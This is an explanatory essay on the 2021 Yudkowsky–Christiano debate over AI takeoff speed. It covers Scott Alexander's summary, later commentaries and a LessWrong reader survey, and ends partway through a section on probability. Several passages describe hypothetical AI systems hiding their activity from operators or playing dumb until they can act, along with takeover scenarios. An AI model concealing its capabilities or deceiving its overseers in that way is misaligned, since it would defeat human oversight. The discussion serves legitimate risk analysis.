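# How readers, forecasters and events have judged the Yudkowsky–Christiano takeoff debate

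## What did Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about, and what was published?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about takeoff, meaning how abruptly advanced artificial intelligence will transform the world. They held most of the debate in chat rooms in the autumn of 2021. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded, published the logs between November 2021 and the end of February 2022.

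Yudkowsky is a self-taught researcher and writer who has argued since the 2000s that a machine much smarter than people would kill them by default. Christiano earned a doctorate in theoretical computer science at Berkeley and then worked at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. By 2021 he ran his own nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Both men think AI could destroy humanity, and Christiano said in the chats that this danger has almost nothing to do with takeoff speed.

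"Takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from modest to transformative effects on the world. Christiano expects a slow, or gradual, takeoff, in which weaker but still very powerful AI transforms the economy before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with the full breadth of human ability) strong enough to take over. Yudkowsky expects a fast, or abrupt, takeoff, in which AI has little visible economic effect until some system crosses a threshold, after which the change is overwhelming.

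The difference matters for planning. Christiano expects people to make the important decisions about AGI in a world that is already visibly going crazy. On the fast view, as he described it in 2018, the world will still look much as it did that year, except that somebody will be about to gain a lead large enough to dictate terms to everyone else.

### The doubling test

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano predicted that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

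Output that doubles in four years grows about 19 percent a year, and output that doubles in one year grows 100 percent. When the two men talked in 2021, Christiano put current growth at 3 to 4 percent, which doubles output roughly every twenty years. So he was predicting that the economy would complete a four-year doubling, at five or six times the usual growth rate, before growth reached 100 percent a year. He also predicted an eight-year doubling (about 9 percent a year) before a two-year doubling (about 41 percent).

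If growth runs at 8, 12, 20 and 40 percent in successive years and then hits 100, Christiano is right, because the first four years multiply output by 2.03. If growth runs at 4 percent for four years and then hits 100, he is wrong, because those four years add only 17 percent. Read literally, the test is fairly lenient, because three ordinary years at 4 percent followed by one year at 78 percent also make a four-year doubling, and few people would call that gradual. Christiano had something smoother in mind, with AI that yields perhaps 50 percent growth arriving years before AI that yields 100 percent.

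The same four-to-one comparison can be applied to older and slower economies. Daniel Kokotajlo, on the wiki of the research group AI Impacts, looked for past cases that would have failed it. One candidate was the 300 years after 1300, when world output doubled without having doubled over the previous 1,200 years. He decided it did not technically count, because output had doubled within the 1,200 years up to the year 1200 and then fallen.

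Yudkowsky was happy to take the other side of the test if an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as the first one-year doubling. He thought the outcome was massively overdetermined, but he disliked the framing. Christiano had described the fast view as growth leaping from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without stopping at 30. Yudkowsky replied that he expected no such year, and that growth would stay near 5 percent until everybody died within seconds. As Christiano noted, this makes the test lopsided as a bet, because Yudkowsky can win only when nobody is left to pay him. They did find one earlier signal, a year in which world output grew 10 percent, clearly because of AI. Yudkowsky said he would accept that as looking like the start of Christiano's scenario.

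The word "slow" has misled people from the start. Christiano argued that a slow takeoff brings large effects sooner, because weaker systems have them too. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect AGI later, and so expect the large effects later too. A LessWrong contributor, in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, begged others to drop the word and suggested "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, compared gradual progress to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden steps but is so steep that nobody would want to ski down it. He was referring to a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which he describes in his post *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson measures takeoff differently, as the time from AI that can do 20 percent of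 human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, which he estimates at about three years.

### Christiano's case

Christiano's basic argument was that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build it first. He also argued that a slightly worse version of a world-transforming AI would transform the world almost as much. He thought this pattern had an excellent historical record, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

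Christiano argued that investment strengthens this pattern. If some sum would train an AGI able to take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been profitable for somebody to raise half that sum, train a system that could merely transform the world, and collect six months of enormous profits. The same reasoning applies to that weaker system and to each one before it, so investors would fill every gap along the way. In 2021 he guessed that the world spent around $10 billion a year on AI research and development and around $100 billion on hardware, and he expected something more like trillions before the decisive stage. With so much investment, he thought, nobody would get far ahead of the rest.

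Christiano granted that leaps happen in neglected fields. Yudkowsky's favourite example of a broken trend was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Christiano explained that individual programmers had set the previous standard before a large laboratory entered the field. In the follow-up chats he estimated that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's stronger successor, was about ten years ahead of the old trend, a bigger jump than he had first allowed.

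Christiano expected recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the work of making better AI, to follow the same pattern. At some point AI would make the whole research field twice as productive. The next doubling might take another six months, and the one after that three. The explosion would start at a pace people could see, because AI would be about as fast as human researchers when it overtook them. If some system could "foom" (slang for runaway self-improvement) in a day, then years earlier another system could have done it in a month, and that one would have gone first. However, he thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI in AI research and then one day changed their minds.

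The objection Christiano took most seriously was that humans and chimpanzees have similar brains but very different effects on the world. He answered that evolution never selected chimps for science or engineering, so a jump in those abilities came as a side effect. He argued that AI developers will push for usefulness throughout, which should make it rise more evenly. He wasn't certain of this, and participants in an earlier online discussion put his view at 70 percent for a soft takeoff and 30 percent for a hard one.

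### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky mostly granted the first premise, saying that one can always find an earlier, weaker version of a technology in hindsight. But he denied that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology must have even a tenth of the impact. Nobody, he argued, published a paper with all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and launched a currency that handled a tenth of the transactions, and no chimpanzee got a tenth of the way to the Moon.

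Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from human evolution. Natural selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals produced, through a modest number of genetic changes, brains that could later build nuclear plants. He concluded that small changes to a mind can unlock a very wide range of abilities at once, including ones that were never selected for. AI developers might come across such a change before their shallower systems had spread through the economy. Christiano replied that engineers optimise for different things than evolution did. Yudkowsky considered this an argument from ignorance, because it inferred that progress would perhaps be smooth merely from the fact that the circumstances differ.

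Yudkowsky thought regulation would keep output on trend until the end. He said that designing a vaccine already takes about a day, while getting permission to sell it takes years. Rules stop people from building houses and crossing borders, and he thought they would also stop an AI that builds houses. In his view, cleverness helps only when there is enough of it to get around the bureaucracy, as he thought Bitcoin's inventor had done. Christiano thought this was plausible for some jurisdictions but improbable for the whole world, and pointed to factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment as places where AI could still raise output. I find no exchange in which either changed the other's mind much on this, though Christiano said his main update of the first evening was that Yudkowsky did not expect sudden commercial successes even from companies that could end the world.

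The third strand is Yudkowsky's view that self-improving AI has a threshold, as a nuclear pile does. If each splitting atom in a pile sets off an average of 0.999 further splits, the reaction dies away, and if it sets off 1.001, the reaction grows. After ten thousand rounds, the first reaction has shrunk about 22,000-fold and the second has grown about 22,000-fold, though an engineer could hardly tell the two piles apart by their parts. Yudkowsky agreed that mediocre self-improvers will come before great ones, but perhaps by only a month or an hour.

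Yudkowsky also argued that an AI's behaviour could change suddenly even if its abilities rose smoothly. An AI that could hide 95 percent of what it was doing would wait, to avoid being caught by its operators, while one sure it could hide everything would act. He also did not expect investors to be crowding the right path. The Wright brothers spent a tiny share of what the world spent on vehicles, and he expected the decisive AI to be a similarly odd prototype outside the mainstream of a trillion-dollar industry. He could imagine the crowded race that Christiano described, but thought everybody would still die in it.

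### From a 2018 essay to twelve chat logs

The argument predates Yudkowsky's exchange with Christiano. In 2008, Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to arrive gradually, like the Industrial Revolution. Thousands of blog readers followed that debate, as Alexander recalls in his 2022 Astral Codex Ten summary, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Christiano posted his essay on 24 February 2018, and AI Impacts published a critique of fast takeoff at about the same time. Fourteen months later, a LessWrong user asked where the rebuttals were and said that the fast view deserved less weight the longer they failed to appear. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that his colleagues had not had time to write one, and that readers should not take their silence for agreement. No long reply appeared for more than two years after that.

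In September 2021 Yudkowsky was arguing about alignment with Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, when Ngo asked him to respond to the essay. On the afternoon of 14 September, Yudkowsky began typing a running commentary on it, section by section, and continued for over four hours. He was blunt, and wrote that he no longer had the energy for calm arguments. Christiano joined at 22:15, and the two talked until after midnight.

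Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy who had written a well-known forecast of when AGI would arrive, joined them on 20–21 September and again on 22–24 September. Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute talked with Yudkowsky between those sessions, and an open group discussion of technology forecasting continued into October. Christiano and Yudkowsky held their last exchange between 19 October and 27 November. MIRI posted the first takeoff log on 22 November, before that exchange ended.

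MIRI's *December 2021 Newsletter* (2021) described the logs as "relatively unedited and raw", and they do contain timestamps, typos, later comments in the margins, and exchanges in which people talk past one another. In *2021 MIRI Conversations*, Bensinger says he edited and posted them, and thanks Matthew Graves for help with the formatting. Both Yudkowsky's and Christiano's names appear on only four of the twelve chat logs in MIRI's index. The rest are largely about alignment.

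The index also has one-line summaries, written by MIRI, Yudkowsky's employer. MIRI describes Christiano as believing that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was already essentially AGI technology that needed only decades of scaling. That is blunter than anything he said in the takeoff chats, where he called GPT-3 "really dumb" and emphasized steady improvement.

MIRI released the last logs on 28 February 2022, and reported in the same newsletter that Yudkowsky and Christiano were arranging a bet on AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad. MIRI then announced on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *AI views and disagreements AMA*, that Christiano, Yudkowsky, Ngo, Nate Soares of MIRI and Rohin Shah of DeepMind would take questions on LessWrong on 2 March.

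Most readers came from those two sites and the Alignment Forum, a narrower site for technical work, so the audience already cared about AI risk. The first takeoff log drew 177 comments on LessWrong alone. Even this audience found the series hard to get through. During the question session, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, one reader cited the site's count of 198,846 words for the whole series and asked whether anyone would invest in summarising it. Bensinger said he did not plan to but hoped others would. He preferred partial summaries that went deep and gave the writer's own view to exhaustive, impersonal ones.

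## How did Scott Alexander and others summarise the debate?

Scott Alexander posted a summary of the debate on Astral Codex Ten on 4 April 2022, about a month after the question session. Earlier posts in the same series had covered Yudkowsky's arguments with Ngo and with Cotra. Alexander explained that the real debate was scattered over several blog posts and chat logs, so he would tell it as if it had all happened at once.

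This makes the post much easier to read than the logs, but it changes who seems to be answering whom. Christiano's "answer" to the argument from chimpanzees comes from his essay of February 2018, and Yudkowsky's "answer" to that comes from his running commentary of September 2021. Yudkowsky therefore has the last word in the exchanges that Alexander quotes from the essay, and the post leaves out most of Christiano's replies in the chats. Only 44 minutes separated the end of Yudkowsky's commentary from Christiano's first message, although Alexander describes the two men as taking potshots from a distance until somebody finally got them into the same chat room.

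### From Hanson to Christiano

Alexander begins with the 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson, which he followed as a new reader. Yudkowsky thought then that takeoff would last between a few hours and a few years, depending on where one started counting. Hanson expected a gradual change that would begin with uploaded human brains. Alexander now considers uploads a less likely starting point because machine learning has advanced so much faster than brain uploading, and he says that the "gradualist torch" has passed to Christiano. Based on a conversation with Christiano, he reports that Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

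Yudkowsky linked Christiano to Hanson more harshly. He wrote that Christiano's 2018 essay came from the same "hostile universe" as Hanson's side of the old debate, and that AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind's protein-structure program) had already refuted Hanson. Christiano replied on LessWrong that GPT-3 was much closer to what he had expected than to what Yudkowsky had. The post shows the similarity between Hanson's and Christiano's views but leaves out this dispute over it, which explains much of the heated tone in the logs.

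Alexander introduces Christiano's view with a graph of British output so smooth that he asks where the Industrial Revolution went. He then describes a slow takeoff as a "gradual exponential curve", which isn't quite Christiano's claim. An exponential curve has a fixed doubling time, so an economy that doubles every 25 years never doubles in four years. Christiano predicts that the doubling time will shrink to eight years, then four, two and one. Later in the post, Alexander quotes a passage that calls this hyperbolic growth.

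Alexander explains why takeoff speed matters. If takeoff is slow, people will see it coming, can test AIs that are slightly below human level, and should build the capacity to steer governments and companies. If it is fast, the theory has to be ready in advance, with no trial and error. The one advantage he sees in a fast takeoff is that whoever has the first such AI will control the whole process and might do everything right. Yudkowsky expected no such control. In his commentary he predicted that the operators would fail to align the system, and that if they held back, somebody else would go ahead and destroy the world. He responded to several of Christiano's scenarios by saying that they might well happen and everyone would still die. Alexander leaves out this repeated response, so his readers may think Yudkowsky's hopes depend more on takeoff speed than they do.

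### The disagreements Alexander attributes to Yudkowsky

Alexander says Yudkowsky doubts the four-year doubling because of "two contingent disagreements and two fundamental disagreements". The contingent ones concern what shows up on a graph of world output, so they would apply even if Christiano were right about the technology.

The first is regulation. Alexander reports Yudkowsky's view, which he says is not a joke, that the world may end before ordinary people can buy self-driving cars, because only the cars need government approval. This summary is fair, though a LessWrong commenter quotes Yudkowsky as offering the guess only "very tentatively". In the chat, Yudkowsky also listed self-driving cars among the things he would expect to see if AGI took at least another ten years, because that is long enough to get approval in many countries.

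The second is deception. Alexander imagines an AI with an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months and needs 800 to build a weapon that would kill everyone. Its best plan is to play dumb for a year, during which growth looks disappointing. Yudkowsky's own version doesn't use IQ and may involve a much shorter delay. He suggested that an AI able to hide 95 percent of its activity might come only two hours before one able to hide everything. He also thought that people would do some of the hiding, which Alexander leaves out. Yudkowsky expected a laboratory whose AI could design mediocre nanotechnology to keep quiet, because the technology wouldn't save the world and showing it off would attract unwelcome attention.

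Alexander doesn't say how many fundamental disagreements there are, but the rest of his post deals with two: whether general intelligence will arrive through a breakthrough, and whether self-improvement will then make progress explosive.

In Alexander's summary, Yudkowsky compares AI to the atomic bomb, which arrived with no "slightly worse nuke" beforehand as a warning. This oversimplifies Yudkowsky's position. He wrote that there had been an almost critical nuclear pile an hour before the first critical one. He accepted that a weaker version exists, but denied that it comes early enough, or does enough, for anyone to notice. Finding a precursor is therefore not enough to refute him.

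Alexander's own numerical example works better. He imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year and can be measured only vaguely. When it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a third-tier journal, and when it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed, though the growth rate is the same. Yudkowsky made a very similar point on LessWrong, saying that smooth trends may underlie abrupt changes in what AI can do, and that nobody knows which point on the trend matches which change. The commenters Matthew Barnett and Gwern had been arguing about this there, and Alexander devotes a late section to them.

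He adds numbers about chimpanzees that are not in Yudkowsky's commentary. He writes that the steps from rhesus monkey to chimp and from chimp to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to conquering the world. He also scales evolutionary time to the history of AI. Seven million of the 500 million years since the Cambrian explosion correspond to about one year of the field's history since 1955, so human-level AI would come about a year after chimp-level AI. A chimp-level AI probably couldn't double the economy, so this would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test.

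Alexander calls this comparison "very very unlikely and forced". A LessWrong commenter did a similar calculation from the origin of life and the appearance of *Homo erectus*, and got about twelve days. Yudkowsky replied that it was a good model of him, and that for a second he had tried to remember where he had said it. The two results differ by a factor of more than twenty-five because the calculations use different starting points, and neither gives much reason to expect AI development to follow the same proportions as evolution.

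Alexander then sides with Christiano on the chimp example. He illustrates Christiano's answer with a company that has never had a sales department. It makes better and better products but sells almost none until the chief executive notices, hires salespeople, and sells millions overnight. This can only happen to a firm that has ignored an obvious way to make money for years. On this argument, evolution had neglected science and technology in the same way, but AI companies are not ignoring such obvious opportunities. Alexander says Christiano convinced him not to give the example too much weight as evidence, and complains that Yudkowsky keeps returning to it after recommending that people stop arguing from analogies.

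The complaint misses how Yudkowsky used the chimps. He offered them as evidence that a small change to a mind's design can unlock a very wide range of abilities, which is an inference about what can be built. Alexander quotes none of the passage that explains this, so the argument he discounts is stronger than the one he reports. This does not overturn Alexander's conclusion, because the existence of such a change does not show when developers will find it. Christiano's point that developers are searching for usefulness all along still favours their finding partial versions first.

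### Reference class tennis

"Reference class tennis" is an old phrase among rationalists, the online community around LessWrong, for trading analogies. One player might argue that takeoff will be slow because AI is an economic transition like the Industrial Revolution, and another that it will be fast because AI is a step in evolution like the one from chimps to humans. In Alexander's parody, the players end up arguing that takeoff will be slow because a computer case resembles a turtle's shell, and fast because AI is dangerous, like tigers.

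Alexander thinks both men tried to avoid trading historical comparisons and neither managed it. Yudkowsky's favourites were Bitcoin, nuclear weapons, humans and chimps, the Wright brothers, AlphaGo and AlphaFold. Christiano's were the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, chess engines, computers, ships and world output. Alexander notes that Yudkowsky had set out most of these in a 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, and had concluded that they contradicted one another too much to settle anything.

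This is a fair description of the debate as a whole, but it treats the two lists as if both men had offered them in the same way. Christiano's essay had asked people who expect a fast takeoff for their best historical examples, and Yudkowsky's list was his reply. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano named hardly any examples. He thought that the essay relied on an unstated comparison with competitive manufacturing, where many small improvements add up to 10 percent a year, and that readers would be more likely to question the comparison if they saw it written down.

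### Elon Musk and the nuclear pile

Alexander thinks Yudkowsky most wants to discuss self-improvement, and he starts with a passage from the 2013 paper. A mind that ran a million times faster than a person would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and would cover the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing in 20.9 hours. Yudkowsky asked whether such minds would still need a year and a half to double the density of transistors on a chip. Alexander gives the naive answer as 0.000015 years. The correct figure is a tenth of that, or about 47 seconds, but the error doesn't affect the point that the pace of past progress depended on how fast the people making it could think.

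Alexander admits that he "got a bit confused" at the comparison with a nuclear pile. He objects that intelligence has nothing equivalent to neutron decay, so any AI that can consistently improve itself is already above the threshold. He instead imagines an immortal Elon Musk who lives in seclusion and has a computer for a brain. The computer is exactly as capable as his present brain, but he can tinker with its algorithms. Suppose his first breakthrough takes a year and adds one point to his IQ. The second might take longer, because he has already found the easiest improvement, or less time, because he is now slightly smarter.

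This question brings back the threshold that Alexander had set aside. If the first breakthrough takes a year and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, fifty take just under ten years, and the total never exceeds ten years however many follow. If each takes 10 percent more time, fifty take over 1,100 years. After two or three breakthroughs, an observer would have trouble telling the two Musks apart. A process in which each step is harder than the last is like a pile whose reaction dies away. Alexander quotes a passage in which Christiano describes such a process while setting out his opponents' argument that some systems will "fizzle out" after a few improvements and others will keep going.

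Two readers had the same confusion in the comments on a later summary, over an AI that makes research 10 percent better. One said its intelligence would go from 10 to 11, then 11.1, then 11.11, and level off. The other replied that it would go from 10 to 11, 12.1 and 13.31, without limit, and the first reader conceded. Both sequences are possible. In the first, each gain leads to another a tenth as large, a multiplication factor of 0.1 in the pile's terms, while in the second each gain leads to one 10 percent larger, a factor of 1.1. Whether there is an explosion depends on which sequence an AI would resemble, and neither reader had addressed that.

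Alexander sides with Christiano here mainly because, as he reads Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky has to assume a long stretch in which better technology yields no returns, followed by a sudden leap. Codex, OpenAI's 2021 code-writing model, already helped AI researchers a little, and Christiano can draw a gradual curve from there to superintelligence. Alexander compares Yudkowsky's position to walking a thousand miles across a gently sloping plateau and claiming that a huge cliff lies just out of sight. He thinks that claim would need positive evidence even if the traveller had already passed three smaller cliffs, and he doesn't see any.

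In Yudkowsky's model, each improvement below the threshold still helps but its effects die out, so the model doesn't require a period without returns. Yudkowsky does need a reason to think that AI will cross the threshold before it contributes enough for people to notice, and Christiano had a good argument against this. Human researchers already improve AI without its help, so the field keeps progressing whatever AI can do alone. If people contribute 100 units of progress a year and AI contributes 1, then 2, then 4, the total rises from 101 to 102 to 104, and AI takes years to match people's contribution. Christiano said in the chat that AI would overtake people when it was roughly as fast as they were, and asked why this would happen only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds.

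Alexander gives nearly the same answer, but presents it as what he thinks Christiano would say. In this version, the human labour needed for each breakthrough falls gradually to 0.001 hours, so the final step to zero makes little difference. He then imagines two replies from Yudkowsky. The first is that no AI can do two-thirds of groundbreaking research without being able to do all of it. Alexander answers that interns in many laboratories do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor. The second is that AI will pass through the intermediate levels in hours or days, which Alexander thinks the arrival of Codex makes unlikely.

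In the real exchange, Yudkowsky instead doubted that anybody could measure the speed of AI progress at all, and asked what would go on the vertical axis of the graph. When Christiano talked about AI doing all of AI research, Yudkowsky said this sounded like something that happens after the end of the world. Alexander's imagined exchange is tidier and easier to judge than the real one, but it hides how far the two men were from agreeing on what to measure.

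### The chat and the verdict

Alexander found the direct conversation "kind of disappointing". He says that both men were on their best behaviour, meaning boring, and spent most of the time trying to work out where they differed. He is right about how they spent the time, but they were less polite than he suggests. Christiano called Yudkowsky's models "bonkers" and said he could not tell whether Yudkowsky was failing to understand him, not trying to, or being annoying for rhetorical effect.

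Alexander says Christiano and Yudkowsky failed to find a bet because Christiano expects steady growth and Yudkowsky expects steady growth until everybody suddenly dies, so the two worlds look alike until it is too late. Yudkowsky gave a similar explanation in the LessWrong comments. Christiano disagreed with him there, saying they probably did differ about the next few years, and offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology that Yudkowsky chose. One of his examples was machine translation, which he guessed was worth about $100 million a year and expected to grow by closer to a factor of two each year than a factor of ten. Alexander adopts Yudkowsky's explanation and leaves out Christiano's claim that they could bet, though he does mention, with little enthusiasm, that they later agreed a bet on the Math Olympiad.

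Alexander's summary weakens Christiano's argument about investment more than any other part of his case. Alexander reports that Christiano expects fewer leaps in heavily funded fields, but omits his reasoning about why investors would have funded a weaker system six months earlier. Alexander rests the gradualist case mainly on common sense and the smoothness of past trends. He also omits Yudkowsky's main reply, written the next day, that Christiano's reasoning assumes a world without secrets. Yudkowsky took the word from the investor Peter Thiel, who uses it for discoverable truths that few people yet know. If the path to AGI is such a secret, somebody could spend $1 billion on it before anybody else has spent $100 million.

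Under the heading "And The Winner Is…", Alexander's verdict is "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally", meaning that forecasters still sided with Christiano but opinion had moved towards Yudkowsky. He bases this on two measures of opinion. On Metaculus, a website that pools people's forecasts, a question based on Christiano's doubling test still favoured Christiano, but less than before the debate. Respondents to a small survey of LessWrong readers had also moved towards Yudkowsky.

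Alexander judges the arguments throughout the earlier sections, and his judgements support only half of the verdict. He sides with Christiano on the chimps and on the gap before superintelligence. He grants that regulation and deception could keep AI's effects off the graphs. He also thinks Gwern makes a good point that it is important news when a trend continues, but doubts that this bears on the dispute. He never names an argument of Yudkowsky's that moved him towards a fast takeoff. Someone who reads only the verdict could easily mistake the second half, which reports other people's opinions, for his own view.

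Alexander gives what he calls the last word to Raemon, a LessWrong commenter. Raemon accepted that some people nod along with Christiano because a gradual world seems more comprehensible and lets them feel useful without a plan for the hard problem, but found that world possibly more frightening. Yudkowsky's circle often talks about a "pivotal act", a single decisive use of the first powerful AI that stops anyone else from building a dangerous one. In a smooth takeoff, nobody can plan such an act with confidence, because other surprising systems may have changed the world before anyone is ready to carry it out. Dumb, boring machine-learning systems could also kill everyone before any AI starts to improve itself, and people who solved that problem would still have to deal with self-improving AI afterwards.

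Alexander himself concludes that everyone is uncertain enough to prepare for both scenarios, and that their relative likelihood matters only in the few cases where preparing for one interferes with preparing for the other. This advice is sensible but slightly at odds with his earlier section on why the question matters, where the two scenarios called for quite different work. He doesn't say how common such conflicts are.

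### Other summaries

Bensinger's contributions were much shorter. He began each log with a sentence or two saying who was talking and what they were following up, and he described the notes in MIRI's index as "extremely cursory". He hoped other writers would go deeper, give their own views, raise objections, and indicate which points had changed their minds a little and which a lot. Alexander does most of this, since he says plainly where he is confused and whom he believes. He does not say how likely he thought a fast takeoff was before or after he read the logs.

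A later summary covered a different log, the group discussion of technology forecasting. Its writer credited Alexander's post as the inspiration and submitted the summary to a UC Berkeley competition for clear explanations of alignment research. The opening section restates the Yudkowsky–Christiano dispute largely as Alexander told it. To explain what Christiano thinks will not happen with AGI, the writer uses the illustration in Alexander's post of the company that forgot its sales department, which Christiano never used himself.

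The rest of this entry draws directly on the logs and, unlike Alexander's summary, includes an attempt to count sudden jumps in technological progress. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts examined 38 technological trends and found ten events in which a single jump equalled at least a century of progress at the earlier rate. They warned against using this as a base rate, because they had looked for trends that might contain jumps. A LessWrong commenter tried to correct for that and arrived at a base rate of 24 percent.

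Shah, the DeepMind researcher, thought the figure for AI should be lower, perhaps 5 percent before allowing for doubts about the method. He could see nothing ahead for AI comparable to the entirely new physics behind nuclear weapons. The field had also had 60 years to make the easy improvements, and a jump exactly at human level is a more specific prediction than a jump somewhere along the way. Bensinger, who took part in the same discussion, distrusted the whole exercise. He argued that physics doesn't depend on what people find impressive, so anyone estimating the effect of the first city-destroying bomb should think about how a bomb might destroy a city, and spend little or no time on the first steam engine or telescope.

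The competition writer also explains where some of Grace's jumps came from, which helps in judging how relevant they are to AI. The Paris Gun, with which Germany shelled Paris in the First World War, sent its shells about six times higher than any earlier human-made object had gone, but height mattered little and the gun achieved little militarily. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was a jump in crossing speed because aeroplanes were already much faster than ships by the time they could fly that far. This second case is closer to what Yudkowsky has in mind, since aeroplanes got faster for years without affecting the Atlantic crossing until their range passed a threshold.

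The writer also covers Thiel's idea of secrets and reports Christiano's answer that technology generally takes a lot of work and that bigger rewards generally attract more people to do it. On that view, secrets exist but become rarer as the stakes rise. Yudkowsky used individual people as counterexamples. He said that Steve Jobs could offer almost any salary and still failed to find a successor with his taste in design. Yudkowsky argued that a gradualist should have expected plenty of near-equals, since human brains differ from each other far less than AI designs do. Christiano replied that we can learn little about gaps in AI progress from gaps between individual people.

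Unlike Alexander, the competition writer names no winner.

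## Did the debate change the minds of readers and forecasters?

Alexander's verdict relied on a survey of LessWrong readers and a Metaculus forecast, both of which moved towards Yudkowsky around the time of the debate. The survey showed a fairly large shift, but only 35 people answered, and they reported their earlier opinions after reading the log. The forecast fell by about four points. The debate could have caused much of that, but the forecast kept falling for years afterwards, and it covers a narrower question than the one the two men debated.

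### Harth's survey

Rafael Harth, a LessWrong user, ran the survey in the comments under the first takeoff log, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He thought knowing how much the log had changed people's minds might show whether more such conversations would be worth having. His form asked readers to rate their views before and after reading on a scale from 1 (Christiano) to 9 (Yudkowsky).

The mean rose from 5.2 to 6.06 and the median from 5 to 7. The group started almost exactly in the middle, and afterwards at least half of them answered 7 or above.

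The median makes the shift look bigger than it was. The mean is the better summary, and it moved by a little less than one step on a scale with eight steps. The 35 people moved a net total of about 30 points, which could mean that 30 of them moved by one point, or that ten moved by three and the rest didn't move. The median of 35 answers is the 18th in order, so if 17 people had started at 7 or above and nobody had chosen 6, a single reader going from 5 to 7 would have moved it by two points.

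Harth's write-up at first described the scale backwards, with 1 for Yudkowsky. Edouard Harris noticed that the conclusion didn't fit the numbers, and Lukas Finnveden checked the form, which had 1 for Christiano. The answers and the conclusion were therefore right, and Harth corrected the description.

The design has more serious weaknesses. Respondents gave both ratings on one form, so the "before" ratings came from memory, and people who have just read something interesting may remember their earlier view as further from it than it was. Harth had no comparison group, such as people who had reread only Christiano's essay that week. The respondents were also self-selected. One commenter wondered about the effect of polling only people who had finished the third post in a MIRI series and clicked a link in the comments. Such people were probably more interested in Yudkowsky's ideas than most,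 although their starting mean of 5.2 suggests that they weren't mostly his supporters.

The survey also covers only one of the logs. When a reader pressed Christiano in the comments about the evolution of humans, he said he thought he and Yudkowsky discussed this in the next log. Readers who took the survey after the first log had seen Yudkowsky's objections at length but not all of Christiano's replies.

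### Why the readers moved towards Yudkowsky

Kokotajlo wrote that he "did not expect those results". He had mainly predicted that the log would polarise readers, and had expected the average to stay about the same or perhaps move slightly towards Christiano.

Another reader asked why anybody would expect that, since Christiano "made almost no arguments" and Yudkowsky made lots. This imbalance seems to best explain the result. By the time Christiano joined the chat, the two were describing their beliefs to find a bet, not explaining why they held them. Most of the log is Yudkowsky's commentary on an essay by Christiano that had been public for more than three years, so a typical reader of the site would already have known Christiano's case, and most of the new material came from Yudkowsky.

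One commenter, however, did not find the debate new. They had hoped for "more solid, well-explained arguments" against the essay and thought Yudkowsky came across as angry and uncharitable. They had imagined an audience that mostly agreed with Christiano and would see the log as confirming its views. Another reader was "floored" by that idea and asked who could have known that Yudkowsky would respond with a long list of developments that hadn't looked like continuous progress at the time.

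Another commenter counted eight examples in the list, including the transformer (the neural-network design behind modern language models) and TPUs (Google's chips for machine learning). The commenter had definitely seen chimpanzees and nuclear weapons used in earlier arguments, and probably the Wright brothers too. The others may well have looked continuous at the time, and Christiano had explicitly disputed AlphaGo, the transformer and TPUs as examples. The commenter was surprised mainly that Yudkowsky hadn't said more about a core of intelligence that current systems lack, or about self-improvement.

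How the list affected readers depended a lot on what they had expected from Yudkowsky. Kokotajlo, who said he was much more on Yudkowsky's side than Christiano's, thought many of the points were good but that the log rehashed the 2013 paper and the debate with Hanson. He believed Yudkowsky could write a far more convincing rebuttal with more effort. After seeing the survey, he thought it more likely that he had mistaken his own confusions for the points Yudkowsky ought to have covered.

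The reader who had been floored described a different benefit, a much better sense of how Yudkowsky sees things. One example was the idea that AI progress usually surprises people even when somebody can draw a trend line through it later. When Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez reported a trend in AI in advance, it apparently stopped as soon as they published. The same reader admitted that they could have understood much of this earlier by reading the 2013 paper more carefully. A nine-point scale can't separate people who now understand Yudkowsky from people who now think he is right, so some of the shift may come from the first group.

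### Conservation of expected evidence

One commenter wasn't surprised by the survey, on the grounds that most people break a rule of probability called conservation of expected evidence. The rule says that your present opinion must equal the average of the opinions you might hold after seeing some evidence, weighted by how likely you think each outcome is. If H is the claim and E is the event of finding the evidence convincing, then

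P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E).

Suppose a reader gives fast takeoff a 50 percent chance. She thinks there is a 70 percent chance that Yudkowsky's log will impress her and raise her estimate to 60 percent. Her current estimate should equal the probability-weighted average of the estimates she might hold after reading, so she must be ready to fall to about 27 percent if the log doesn't impress her (0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.27 ≈ 0.50). If she would instead stay at 50 percent when unimpressed, that average is 57 percent, and she should hold that estimate before reading.

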